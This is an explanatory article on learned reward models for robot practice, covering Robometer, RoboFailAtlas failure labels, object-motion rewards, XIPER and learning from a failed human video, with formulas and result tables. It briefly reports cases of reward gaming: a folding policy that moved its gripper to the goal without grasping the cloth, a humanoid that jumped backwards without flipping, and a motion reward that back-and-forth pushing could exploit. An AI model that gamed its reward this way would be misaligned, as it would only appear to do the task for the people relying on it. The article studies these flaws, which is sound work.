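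Robometer can also sort recorded runs by quality. Each of two tasks on the Trossen robot had three successes, two partial successes and two failures. For both tasks, the five runs whose predicted progress correlated best with time were the three successes and two partial successes. Robometer was less reliable on 100 runs by a different robot. Averaged over seven tasks, it detected 77 per cent of the failures but also rejected 30 per cent of the successes.

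### Labelling what went wrong

A preference label records which run is worse, but not why. For *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected much more detailed labels. They ran one robot policy, π0.5, on 85 simulated tasks and kept all 85,969 failures and 38,385 successes. They then labelled 29,500 runs from 50 of the tasks.

Each failure has labels for what went wrong (36 types, such as losing a grip), which task condition was not met (15 types), and whether the robot recovered. A vision-language model proposed the labels, and people checked some of them. The model's labels agreed with a human reference 82.2 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent agreement between two human annotators.

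Zhao and colleagues also replaced the clock with a checklist. They divided each task into phases and each phase into steps. If $c_i$ of the $n_i$ steps in phase $i$ are complete and still valid, progress through a task with $m$ phases is

$$A = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{c_1}{n_1} + \frac{c_2}{n_2} + \cdots + \frac{c_m}{n_m}\right)$$

For the pen task, one phase might be reaching and grasping the pen, and another might be moving it over the cup and releasing it. Progress is 0.5 once the robot has the pen. If the pen slips out of the gripper, the grasp no longer counts and progress falls to 0.25. It returns to 0.5 when the robot picks the pen up again. Dropping and regrasping the pen therefore adds no net reward, however long it takes. However, someone has to define the steps for every task.

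The reward model predicts progress $\hat{A}$, final success $\hat{T}$ and the failure labels. At each check $k$ during practice, the robot's reward is

$$r_k = \hat{A}_k - \hat{A}_{k-1} + d_k\hat{T}_k - p_k^{\text{type}} - d_k\,p_k^{\text{out}}$$

where $d_k$ is 1 at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise. The last two terms are penalties for the predicted types of failure and for conditions that remain unmet at the end.

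Zhao and colleagues used this reward to improve π0.5 on five simulated tasks, with 100 test attempts per task.

| Reward used in practice | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.0% |
| The simulator's own signal of final success | 40.8% |
| Predicted progress and success | 40.0% |
| Predicted progress and success, with failure penalties | 50.6% |

Without the penalties, the learned reward did no better than the simulator's success signal. The penalties probably helped by giving the robot feedback at the moment something went wrong. More accurate progress predictions can't explain the improvement, because the model that also predicted failures had a slightly larger progress error (0.096) than the model that didn't (0.086).

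Zhao and colleagues also used the failure labels to choose training data. They identified the actions that failed most often and trained the policy on successful demonstrations of those actions, which raised the average success rate to 46.2 per cent. Training on the same amount of randomly chosen demonstration data raised it to only 39.6 per cent.

### Why earlier models scored poorly on RoboFailAtlas

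Zhao and colleagues tested earlier reward models on 2,951 labelled runs. They evaluated each model by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Average progress error | Success AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.256 | 0.52 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.254 | 0.54 |
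| DenseReward | 0.336 | 0.64 |
| Robometer | 0.341 | 0.75 |
| Zhao and colleagues' model, progress and success only | 0.086 | 0.995 |

DenseReward, another 2026 model, learned from about 27,000 recordings, including simulated failures. Of the earlier models, the two with the most exposure to failures were the best at recognising success, but they made larger errors than RoboReward when estimating progress.

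Most of the gap to the last row probably reflects that model's familiarity with the test conditions. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 23,608 runs of the same policy, in the same simulator and on the same 50 tasks. It also learned their checklist definition of progress, while the other models had learned different definitions. They also judged the earlier models' success predictions by the final progress score, although Robometer has a separate output for success.

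Zhao and colleagues also trained their model on only 10 of the 50 tasks, and its AUC across all 50 was still 0.975, which suggests that the simulator and the policy mattered more than the tasks. Nobody has shown that the model would do as well on a physical robot or on failures by a different policy.

### Do people always succeed and robots always fail?

If human videos were all successes and robot videos were all failures, a reward model could learn to give high rewards whenever a human hand is visible. Only one of these two conditions holds in the available datasets.

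Videos of people mostly show successes. Verghese and Atkeson say that large datasets of people doing everyday tasks generally contain only successful demonstrations. In Robometer's training data, all the recordings labelled as failures come from robots.

Most robot recordings are successes. About 80 per cent of Robometer's training recordings are expert robot demonstrations, and 13 per cent come from datasets that mix successes with failures. Even if every run in the mixed datasets had failed, failures would make up only about 14 per cent of the two groups combined.

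The share of failures in a dataset depends more on who controls the robot than on whether a robot does the task. Robots under human control mostly succeed in these datasets because the collectors wanted demonstrations and discarded failed attempts. Robots running their own policies often fail. In RoboFailAtlas, 69 per cent of the runs are failures, and Liang and colleagues say that the vast majority of RoboArena runs are too.

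Pooling data carelessly could therefore create the problem. If a team combined 100 human successes with 100 random runs from RoboFailAtlas, the rule "a visible hand means success" would be right for about 85 per cent of the videos.

Robometer's comparisons offer some protection against the model judging a video by the body in it. Each dataset that mixes successes and failures uses one type of robot, so when the model compares a success and a failure from the same dataset, it can't use the body to tell which is better. The program can also rewind a human video to produce a bad example with a human hand in it.

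The mixed datasets include only three types of robot, and about 73 per cent of their recordings come from simulation. Robometer's training therefore included few or no real failures for most of the 21 robot types. It still ranked attempts by the SO-101 well, with a tau of 0.87, but that result comes from only 30 recordings.

### Rewarding the motion of objects

Verghese and Atkeson avoid progress labels by learning how objects should move. For each task, such as opening a microwave, they collect matching clips from large datasets of first-person video. One program outlines the relevant objects and another tracks points on them. A network then learns to predict where those points will be in the next frame.

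The robot's reward at each step depends on whether the objects move in the predicted direction. If $\hat{\delta}_i$ is the predicted movement of point $i$ and $\delta_i$ is its observed movement, the reward is

$$r_t = \sum_i \max\left(\frac{\hat{\delta}_i \cdot \delta_i}{\lVert\hat{\delta}_i\rVert\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert},\; 0\right)$$

A point that moves exactly as predicted adds 1. If a point is predicted to move 3 units right and 4 up but moves 4 right and 3 up, it adds 0.96. A point that moves in the opposite direction adds 0.

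A hesitation in a human video now affects only the steps in which it occurs. The reward also depends much less on the demonstrator's body, since it is based on the microwave door's movement rather than the hand's. When a robot missed the handle but pulled back anyway, it got no reward because the door hadn't moved.

Verghese and Atkeson compared this reward with VIP, which learns from human video how far in time each image is from the goal. They gave a real robot arm ten demonstrations of each task and let it practise for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The table shows the average of three training runs, with 20 test attempts each.

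| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45.0% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Practice with VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one run of the folding task, it learned to move its gripper straight to where the fold should end, without picking up the cloth. The difference between VIP's results and the motion predictor's isn't due only to how each method defines progress, because VIP is a general model that works from an image of the goal, whereas the motion predictor had trained on videos of the specific task.

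The motion reward has weaknesses too. It doesn't depend on how far a point moves, so a tiny movement in the right direction earns as much as a large one. It also doesn't subtract anything when the robot reverses its progress, so pushing a door back and forth could earn more than opening it once. The method still depends on time, because the network uses $t/T$ as an input to determine which stage of the task it should predict.

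The reward also still depends on successful demonstrators. If people in the videos regularly dropped pens beside the cup, the network would learn to predict that movement and the robot would earn reward for copying it. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called *XIPER* that has the same dependence. XIPER converts the robot's images to look like the expert's, then rewards the robot when a video model trained on expert recordings assigns a high probability to the next frame. If that model had been trained on failures, the robot would earn a high reward for repeating them.

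### Learning from one failed video

A person who falls while jumping onto a box has usually run up and crouched correctly first. *TRACK-AND-COMPLETE* (Idrees and Choi, 2026) uses this correct beginning to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The method needs only one video of a person's failed attempt.

One program reconstructs the person's movements in 3D and adapts them to the robot's joints. GPT-5 infers the person's goal from video frames and writes three possible reward functions for finishing the task. It also estimates when the movement stops being useful. The researchers briefly train a policy with each reward function and continue with the one that leads to the most successes.

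At time $t$, the robot's reward is

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}}(s_t) + \lambda(t)\, r_{\text{track}}(s_t, \hat{s}_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's state and $\hat{s}_t$ is the person's, adapted to the robot's body. The tracking reward encourages the robot to copy the person. Its weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero shortly before a chosen release time, after which the robot has only the task reward to guide it. Idrees and Choi vary the release time during training so that the robot learns to take over from different points.

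| Task | Task reward only | Video beginning plus task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 0% | 99.3% |
| Kick a football into a goal | 0% | 100% |
| Walk along a log | 0% | 100% |
| Jump onto a box | 0% | 75.8% |
| Handstand | 0% | 56.3% |
| Backflip | 0% | 41.7% |

With the task reward alone, the robot nearly always stayed upright but never completed a task. The failed videos therefore gave the robot a way to reach states from which it could succeed, which the inferred goal did not provide.

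It was hard to tell from the video where the useful part ended. For the handstand, GPT-5 estimated that the movement stopped being useful after 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, when the attempt first appeared to go wrong. The robot succeeded most often when it followed the person for about 6.7 seconds, because by then it was upside down with its hands on the ground and only had to hold the pose. Labeling every frame after the first visible mistake as bad would have discarded the most useful part of the video.

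Turning upside down added only 0.05 to the written reward for the backflip, so when the robot stopped following the person early, it jumped backwards and landed without flipping. Idrees and Choi could detect this because they had written their own success test for each task.

The researchers also chose videos with a useful beginning and a goal that was achievable in the simulator. Unlike a wheeled robot or a two-fingered gripper, a humanoid can copy much of a person's movement directly. The method has not yet been tested on hardware or on tasks that need fingers.
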